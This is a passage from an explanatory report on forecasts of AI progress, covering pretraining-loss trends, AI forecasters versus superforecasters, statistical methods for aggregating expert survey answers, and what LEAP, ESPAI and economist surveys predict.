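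Pretraining loss changed much more abruptly. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have expected OpenAI to take a year to make the improvement it then made in under two months.

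The faster fall may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. If so, someone who extends the line from the 2026 models alone will expect far too much progress. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December for why ECI shows no comparable break. They suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which loss doesn't capture.

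AI's usefulness at work can also lag far behind a benchmark trend, even when the trend holds. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam's estimate of the best 80% horizon in September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from ECI rather than taking it from a METR measurement, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

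METR gives good reasons to expect AI models to do worse in most jobs than on its tasks. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave its own work to six models. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A respondent who extends a benchmark trend to answer a question about jobs is therefore likely to expect change too soon.

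### AI models as forecasters

AI models can look up a data series and extend it themselves, and on one test they now forecast about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives July 2026 results for the institute's benchmark. The benchmark's questions come from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices, and from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

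The institute found no statistically significant difference between that system and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equal. On the platform questions, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. However, the institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

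Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that comparison and to the conditions in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have shown that teams are more accurate than individuals. Both objections are sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

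Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. This is a serious objection to the results on platform questions, but a weaker one to the results on data series that nobody bets on. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based sources. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment says this will only provide more recent human forecasts unless the superforecasters can work together and update their forecasts.

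## Combining many answers into one forecast

Grace and colleagues calculated ESPAI's best-known result, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, by fitting a curve to each respondent's three numbers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much each decision in this method matters. Changing the type of curve had almost no effect, but changing what went into the average moved the main date by decades.

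### From three numbers to a curve

Suppose Ana answers the version of the survey that asks for dates. She thinks HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 20 and 90% likely within 50, which were the median answers in 2023. Another respondent gets the version that asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. To average the two, the analysts need a probability from each person for the same year, so they draw a curve through each person's three points.

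Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within t years is:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts can adjust only k, which sets the shape, and θ, which stretches the curve along the time axis. Doubling θ doubles every date, so the ratio between two dates depends on k alone. Ana's 50% date is four times as far away as her 10% date, so k must be about 1.5. Her 50% date is 20 years away, so θ must be about 17 years. The curve then reaches 90% at about 53 years, which happens to be close to her answer of 50.

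If she had answered 150 years instead, her answers would set three conditions, F(5) = 0.1, F(20) = 0.5 and F(150) = 0.9, and two unknowns generally can't satisfy all three.

The analysts then have to pick the curve that misses by least, and the result depends on how they measure a miss. If Ana's probabilities are pᵢ and the curve's are qᵢ, two possible measures are:

Squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

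Log loss = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

For the answers of 5, 20 and 150 years, the best gamma curves by each measure are roughly these:

| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Curve with the least squared error | 10% | 50% | 99.95% |
| Curve with the least log loss | 16% | 39% | 92% |

Squared error penalizes the 10-percentage-point miss at 150 years the same as a 10-point miss in the middle of the curve, even though Ana gave odds of 9 to 1 and the curve gives about 2,000 to 1. Log loss grows without limit as a curve approaches certainty about something the respondent doubted, so fitting with it produces a curve that misses all three points by a little.

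Grace and colleagues used squared error to fit their curves. In one real example from Adamczewski, this changed a respondent's 90% to 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He prefers log loss to squared error, but his first choice is a flexible type of curve that passes through all three points. He developed this type of curve himself and the software for it is a paid service, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check his results.

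The combined forecast barely changed when he tried log loss, his flexible curves and several other standard distributions. He doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The shape of the curve matters more at dates for which nobody gave an answer. Respondents who gave probabilities gave none for dates less than 10 years ahead, so any five-year figure for them comes from the curve.

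### Three ways to average

Once each respondent has a curve, an analyst can choose a year, read off each person's probability and combine them. Grace and colleagues took the mean. Choosing a probability and averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people entered enormous numbers of years, which distort the average.

The median avoids that problem, and it gives consistent results whether it is taken over probabilities for a given year or over years for a given probability. If at least half the respondents see at least a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, then the median probability for 2060 is at least 50%, and the median year for a 50% chance is 2060 or earlier.

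A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is 0.0335, which converts to a probability of about 3.2%, while the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to about 1%.

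With only two people, the median is the same as the mean. Five people show how the three rules differ:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.4% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 0%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.4% | 5% | 0% |

The geometric mean is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%. That is appropriate if the person who answered 0.01% has good grounds for it, such as knowing that nobody will run the test before the deadline. It also helps if she has a record of giving very low probabilities to things that then hardly ever happened. Few respondents to AI surveys have such a record, and many probably enter 0% to mean "very unlikely".

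Answers of 100% are no more trustworthy. A commenter on the forum post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* thought it would be strange for people to write 100% when they meant something like 90%, and concluded that they were overconfident. Whether the cause is rounding or overconfidence, one such answer shouldn't determine the combined forecast. The geometric mean can't be used in ESPAI without adjustment, because in almost any year many of the curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

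One remedy is to limit extreme answers, for example by counting every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. The first row of the table becomes 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and its geometric mean rises from 7.7% to 18%, almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found that the two means also roughly matched in the ESPAI data when he applied these limits. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a little like disbelieving any answer below 10% or above 90%. He considers that extreme, since the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. But the choice of limits changes the result so much that he doesn't recommend using limits for a headline figure either.

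Another weakness of the ordinary mean is that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces one that is not well calibrated, a result from statistics that Murphy and colleagues note. Suppose two people both start from 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1 and forecast 94%, but all three rules for combining forecasts give 80%. The problem is smaller when respondents share more of their evidence, and AI researchers who read the same papers probably share most of theirs.

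Taking the median for each scenario can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 70% and 20%, and the third gives 20%, 10% and 70%. The median for each scenario is 20%, so the three medians add up to only 60%. Murphy and colleagues report means for LEAP's scenario question for this reason. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", while the median expectation was 20%.

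### Why the rule matters most for early dates

The answers that people typed, before any curve fitting, already show the gap between mean and median:

| Chance of | Within | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI | 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| Full automation of labor | 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| Full automation of labor | 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
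| Full automation of labor | 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The means for HLMI are 4 to 8 percentage points higher than the medians. That difference hardly matters at 40 years, but at 10 years the mean is nearly double the median. For dramatic events in the near future, most people give very low probabilities and a few give high ones, which raise the mean but not the median. For much later dates, most people are nearly certain the event will have happened, and the remaining doubters pull the mean below the median. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, full automation of labor (FAOL) and all four individual occupations he checked.

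The mean and the median differ most, as a ratio, in the part of the curve that covers a five-year forecast. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts give some event a 1% chance within five years and the other 20 give it 40%. The mean is 8.8% and the median is 1%. If those 20 said 99% instead, the mean would rise to 20.6% but the median would stay at 1%.

A government should use the mean if it thinks each of the 100 respondents is equally likely to understand the situation. If preparing for the event costs 5% of the damage it would prevent, preparation is worthwhile at the mean of 8.8% but not at the median of 1%. The median is safer if the 20 respondents who gave high estimates may have misread the question or wanted to make a point. The government can't tell which case it is in from a single published number, but the full set of answers would at least show the two camps.

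Respondents' fitted curves for FAOL fall into two large groups in 2080 and 2100, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%. Few are near the middle, so a modest change in who responds could move the median a long way.

### A later date from the same answers

For his headline forecast, Adamczewski uses the median and his flexible curves, and he also merges the answers about HLMI and FAOL. He argues that the two questions should in principle get the same forecast, even though the difference in wording leads to very different answers.

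| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL date of 2110 for the original method is six years earlier than the one that Grace and colleagues published.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from merging the two questions. For either question alone, his method and the original one give nearly the same 50% date. Using the median has more effect at the two ends, where it makes the combined forecast look more certain. His 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for the original HLMI curve and 792 for the FAOL curve.

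Merging also requires choosing how much weight to give each question, and the data don't determine that choice. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal influence. If he had pooled all the answers without resampling, HLMI would have had about 69% of the weight and the combined date would have been earlier.

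His best argument for merging is that Grace and colleagues already combine people who named dates with people who gave probabilities, even though the two groups' forecasts are 17 years apart. They therefore can't object to merging in general. But those two groups were forecasting the same event under the same definition. If some respondents took "every task" to mean something easier than "every occupation", then 2073 combines forecasts of two different things.

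Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement and "very low" confidence that the median is. The 2073 date is therefore best read as a test of how far reasonable choices can move the result, not as a correction of 2047. The first column matters more for someone planning five or ten years ahead. The same survey can give complete automation a one-in-five chance by 2031 or by 2048, depending on how the answers are combined.

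### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast reflects both people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If person i expects a value of μᵢ with a standard deviation of σᵢ, and the average of all n people's expected values is μ, then:

Total variance = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ)²

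The first term is the average of people's own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose Ana expects the best AI system to score 60 on next year's programming test and Ben expects 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their uncertainty contributes (10² + 10²)/2 = 100. Their forecasts average 70 and each is 10 points from that average, so their disagreement also contributes 100, for a total variance of 200.

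The same total can arise in very different ways:

| Ana | Ben | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, give or take 10 | 80, give or take 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 56, give or take 2 | 84, give or take 2 | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| 70, give or take 14.1 | 70, give or take 14.1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the second row, at least one of the forecasters is badly wrong, so it would be worth having them compare their reasons. In the third row the forecasters already agree, so an organiser who wants a narrower forecast needs new evidence.

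Murphy and colleagues applied this formula to the first three LEAP surveys. They turned each expert's quantiles into a full distribution and then mixed them. Across all the questions that allowed it, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%.

The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement varies by question and date. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the combined standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. The variance from uncertainty therefore grew about 12-fold and the variance from disagreement about 20-fold. The experts had similar views of the present but disagreed more about later years. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, disagreement already made up 59% of the variance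 for 2027. A quarter of experts expected such drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved drugs by 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Three quantiles don't show how likely each person thinks the more extreme outcomes are, so the analysts have to assume those probabilities, and variance is very sensitive to them. Murphy and colleagues therefore also publish simpler ranges taken directly from the answers.

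Some of what the formula counts as disagreement may also come from how the questions were worded. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion in ESPAI unstable rather than divided.

### What to publish beside the median

Adamczewski's first recommendation, and the one he is most confident in, is to show the range of answers. In his combined ESPAI forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of complete automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Even on the narrower question of whether AI will be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

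Earlier ESPAI charts had a shaded band that readers could easily mistake for this range. The band was a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of respondents. It was narrow because there were so many respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

He also advises against publishing only the date for a 50% chance. His short version for the press is that complete automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. His even shorter version, that it is most likely to happen between 2048 and 2103, is worse for anyone with near-term responsibilities because it leaves out the 20% chance that it happens sooner.

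Summaries can just as easily omit the conditions attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute did better than most in its summary of LEAP's spring 2026 survey. It gave the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, 2050, along with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It also stated that these dates assume artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 falls from 50% to roughly 40% (0.8 × 50%).

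An average rating can rise even when a sizeable minority of respondents lower theirs. According to the same summary, experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact higher on average than in the first survey. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one point, but 11% lowered it by more than one point.

Numbers can also mislead when they are given without the reasons behind them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes this complaint in comparing two accounts of LEAP's fifth survey that the institute published in February 2026. One question asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment quotes the institute's blog post as calling superforecasters "the most bullish group on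 automated forecasting progress".

According to the full report, as Good Judgment quotes it, forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Some said that many of the questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where AI gains more from quick access to data than from good judgment. Others pointed out that the human score dated from 2024, while new AI systems were still being tested against it. For example, if 20 systems each had a 5% chance of passing the mark by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. A superforecaster could therefore name an early date because she thought the test was too easy to beat.

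Good Judgment overstates its case in claiming that the report tells "a very different story". The dates are the same in both accounts, and the blog post mentioned that the significance of the milestone "is debated". Good Judgment also doesn't count how many superforecasters had these doubts, and it quotes one who thought beating their median would be "brutally hard". But it is right about the word "bullish". The superforecasters were the group most optimistic about the date, and readers would naturally take the word to mean they were also the most impressed by AI's forecasting.

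Some of the reasons missing from the blog post proved informative. The doubters had expected AI to have an advantage on questions drawn from data series, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported preliminary results in which 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on those questions. Only two did so on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgment about one-off events. The blog post could have conveyed the doubts in one more sentence. A better survey would also have asked how likely AI was to beat superforecasters who work in teams and update their forecasts. People who expected an early AI win on the benchmark could then have shown how much they thought it would mean.

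## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

LEAP offers the most detailed recent forecasts, because its experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions almost every month. In its surveys from late 2025 to July 2026, the median expert expected data centres to expand hugely by 2030 but did not expect AI to match top professionals in every kind of desk work until around 2050.

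### What the LEAP panel expects

The 2050 date, from the survey of April and May 2026, is the median forecast for when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a slightly earlier median of 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 20% that AGI arrives by 2039, after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. The chance reaches 50% only around 2057, based on a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2065.

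Other answers concern the next few years more directly. These are medians, except for the last row, which gives shares of respondents:

| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the largest class of data centres at the end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | Nov–Dec 2025 | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Year by which three companies with at most five full-time staff are 50% likely to be worth $10 billion each | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
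| Year by which the US, UK or EU is 50% likely to have restricted the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 2030 | 2030 | – |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Expect AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years to be positive | April–May 2026 | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

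The public is the least hopeful group about AI's overall impact, but it also gives the lowest chance of a major accident or attack. It may expect AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad. On the scale that compares AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, the public's average was 7.25, against 8.06 for experts. About 73% of experts but only 49% of the public expect AI to make people better at solving problems. About two thirds of each group expect people to become worse at forming relationships.

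In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that if a harmful event happens, it will happen by 2031. This implies an overall chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

The same survey included questions that assume slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, based on LEAP's scenarios. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 in the slow scenario and $70 billion in the rapid one, up from $21 billion in 2025. For 2030, the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The institute reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. Estimates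 this small depend heavily on the response format, so that ratio is not very reliable. Comparing the scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of faster AI progress, because a world with rapid progress might also have looser regulation.

In the survey of June and July 2026, panelists forecast the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert thought the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 in 2030. But most forecasts of the world's average life satisfaction in 2040 were barely above today's level, whatever the speed of progress. Panelists pointed out that the financial crisis and COVID-19 had hardly changed life satisfaction either.

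People can also give the same forecast for different reasons. In late 2025, the median expert expected that through 2040, about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have a year of experience or less, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists blamed AI and others the wider economy. If junior hiring stays low, the forecast will be accurate, but we still won't know which explanation was right.

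### Economists expect capable AI but modest growth

In a March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The economists thought it more likely than not that AI capabilities would progress substantially by 2030, but their economic forecasts stayed close to past trends. As reasons, they cited the time companies need to adopt new technology, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier inventions.

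Asking economists to assume rapid progress separates their doubts about the technology from their doubts about its effects. Even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, they expect US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These are large changes, but growth was also fast after the Second World War, and a smaller share of adults worked before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

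Simple arithmetic shows why beliefs about effects matter so much. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.3% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is:

0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 2.5%

Her forecast would rise more if she expected rapid AI progress to bring much faster growth than if she only thought such progress more likely. Raising its chance from 14% to 50% would lift her forecast only to 2.9%. If she kept the chance at 14% but expected growth of 10% in that case, her forecast would rise to 3.4%.

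Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts varied much more for the rapid scenario than overall. The typical answer of 2.5% growth therefore doesn't show how unsure economists are about what very capable AI would do. If progress is rapid, LEAP's experts expect somewhat higher growth, with a median forecast of 5% for advanced economies in 2050 and a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

Economists and the public also want different policies. About 72% of economists support retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 14% support a government job guarantee and 37% a universal basic income. The public favours all three.

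### From early 2027 to the middle of the century

Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the term in an essay as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but would have liked a more precise one, with earlier milestones that people could check. He restates it in testable terms, works out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like, and concludes that the prediction probably won't come true.

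Some of the leaders' best-known statements are warnings rather than forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. "Could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. His suggestion is also hard to compare with the economists' forecast of labor force participation, because the labor force includes people who are looking for work. Company leaders gain when investors are enthusiastic, but Todd judges that they were only a little too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026.

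AI Digest's survey probably comes closest to the views of AI safety specialists, although anyone could take part. It was created with help from the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median respondent in the 2025 round expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. A new round on developments in 2026 closed on 25 January.

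AI Impacts has released a newer ESPAI, which surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 2023 forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 is now mainly of historical interest, because respondents made it about a year before the first reasoning models came out.

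| Who | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| AI Digest respondents | 2025 round | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Superforecasters on LEAP | Spring 2026 | AGI for desk work, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
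| AI researchers in ESPAI | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Experts on LEAP | Spring 2026 | AGI for desk work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

(The figure for markets and models comes from Sarma and colleagues.)

AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's panelists disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance, and differences between the definitions can't explain this spread. AI Digest's respondents gave a date 20 years earlier even though their definition covers every cognitive task, while LEAP's allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. LEAP also requires an affordable product and the agreement of most panelists, but meeting these conditions would hardly take two decades once the technology existed.

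The panel's own long-range forecast is also hard to reconcile with the economists' answer about 2030. Economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario by that year, and AI in that scenario is at least close to AGI. LEAP's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The economists may be more optimistic, or the difference may come from the question's wording. They were asked how likely the rapid scenario was to be the best match of three, and it could be the best match without every part of it coming true.

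*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how fast they expect AI to progress. Someone could want this because she expects very fast progress, or because she thinks even moderate progress is dangerous.

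### Why some people expect very fast progress

A modest version of the argument assumes only that present trends will continue. In March 2025 Todd listed four sources of progress: training larger models, using reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. He expected all four to keep working until 2028, and so far they have.

A stronger version relies on feedback, where AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. METR notes that if recent trends hold, AI agents may in less than a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. In some economic models, automating AI research would then compress many years of progress into months.

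Economists have modelled a similar loop for the whole economy. Karger and colleagues describe work by Trammell and Korinek in which AI automates both production and research. More output then pays for more machines and more research, which raise output again, so that growth itself keeps getting faster. Suppose the first doubling of output takes ten years, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before:

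10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 years

Mathematically, output doubles infinitely many times within 50 years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but the calculation shows why a small change in assumptions can produce such dramatic forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues also cite, give about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labor across the economy. They accept that regulation, physical constraints and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could each prevent it.

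### Why others expect slow progress or slow effects

The feedback loop weakens if AI can't do some part of the work. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of a job in no time at all, and people need as long as before for the rest. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half of a job instantly, the job gets done twice as fast. At 80% it gets done five times as fast, and at 90% ten times. A research team whose experiments take weeks to run, or a hospital that needs a nurse at the bedside, may therefore gain much less than the abilities of its AI would suggest. The argument weakens as AI takes over the remaining tasks, so it depends on whether the last 10% or 20% will stay beyond AI's abilities for years.

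Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, one of the lowest estimates that Karger and colleagues review. He argues that most of the tasks AI could affect are low-value, hard to automate reliably, or both. He was judging the AI of the time and how much of it would realistically be adopted in the near term. Better models would change his judgment about AI more easily than his judgment about adoption.

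In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the timing of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, AI could prove hard theorems for years before a company trusted it to decide which products to develop.

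These three researchers would therefore disagree with Acemoglu about capabilities but, like him, expect delays. Their disagreement with people who expect an explosion is harder to settle soon, because both views are consistent with impressive test results and little change in national growth figures over the next year or two. Progress on long, open-ended projects would be better evidence.

The time needed to develop robots is another reason for later dates. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* quotes a Wall Street forecast that a general-purpose humanoid robot for household chores is about a decade away, or around 2035. Someone who accepts that forecast can still expect AI to transform desk work by 2030.

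### A small test of the case for acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to pinpoint where such views differ. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines increases in computing power with improvements in methods.

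Participants estimated the probability that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would require three years' growth in each year. In the earlier example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Three years' growth in one year would then be a factor of 9³, or 729. If computing power still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 243, or 3⁵, which is five years' usual progress in one. Both groups thought a sharp speed-up in computing power unlikely, so most of the acceleration would have to come from methods.

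The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups also gave forecasts that assumed various hypothetical developments. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. High scores on RE-Bench, whose research problems take about a day, would not settle much, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

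Nearly all of this convergence came from the superforecasters. An expert who moves from 20% to 20.5% either was already almost sure that AI would manage the month-long projects or thinks that the projects reveal little about acceleration. The second possibility would be a problem for METR's conclusion, because the groups could then agree on a number while disagreeing about why the projects matter. With only eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person's answer could also change it considerably.

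The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster as bad as COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the experts' estimates remained far higher.

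Some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what the AI in question could do, not just what effects it would have. In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. A follow-up could remove this ambiguity by describing the system's abilities directly instead of the growth in effective compute. It would also need more participants. METR presents the pilot as only suggestive, partly because some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and the experts were not typical of AI researchers.

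### New respondents or the same ones

ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions were identical in the three rounds, so changes in wording can't explain the shift. But each round polled whoever was publishing at the time and chose to answer, rather than following the same people.

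The median date in such a survey can change even if nobody changes their mind, if the mix of respondents does. Suppose some researchers always say that HLMI is 20 years away and the others always say 60. If the 20-year group grows from 40% of respondents in one survey to 60% in the next, the median falls from 60 years to 20. People who joined the field because recent AI impressed them could shift the median in this way, though probably by much less over the single year from 2022 to 2023.

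A panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people again. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again about nine months later, to rate AI's impact by 2040. Both groups' average ratings rose, while the public's hardly changed. The share of these experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on the level of electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from "technology of the decade", the level below, to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

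Most people's ratings changed little. Roughly 40 people raised their rating by more than a point, and about 29 lowered it by as much. That difference alone could easily be due to chance, since people don't answer such a vague question exactly the same way twice. The rise in the averages and the change in the most common answers are better evidence of a real but modest shift.

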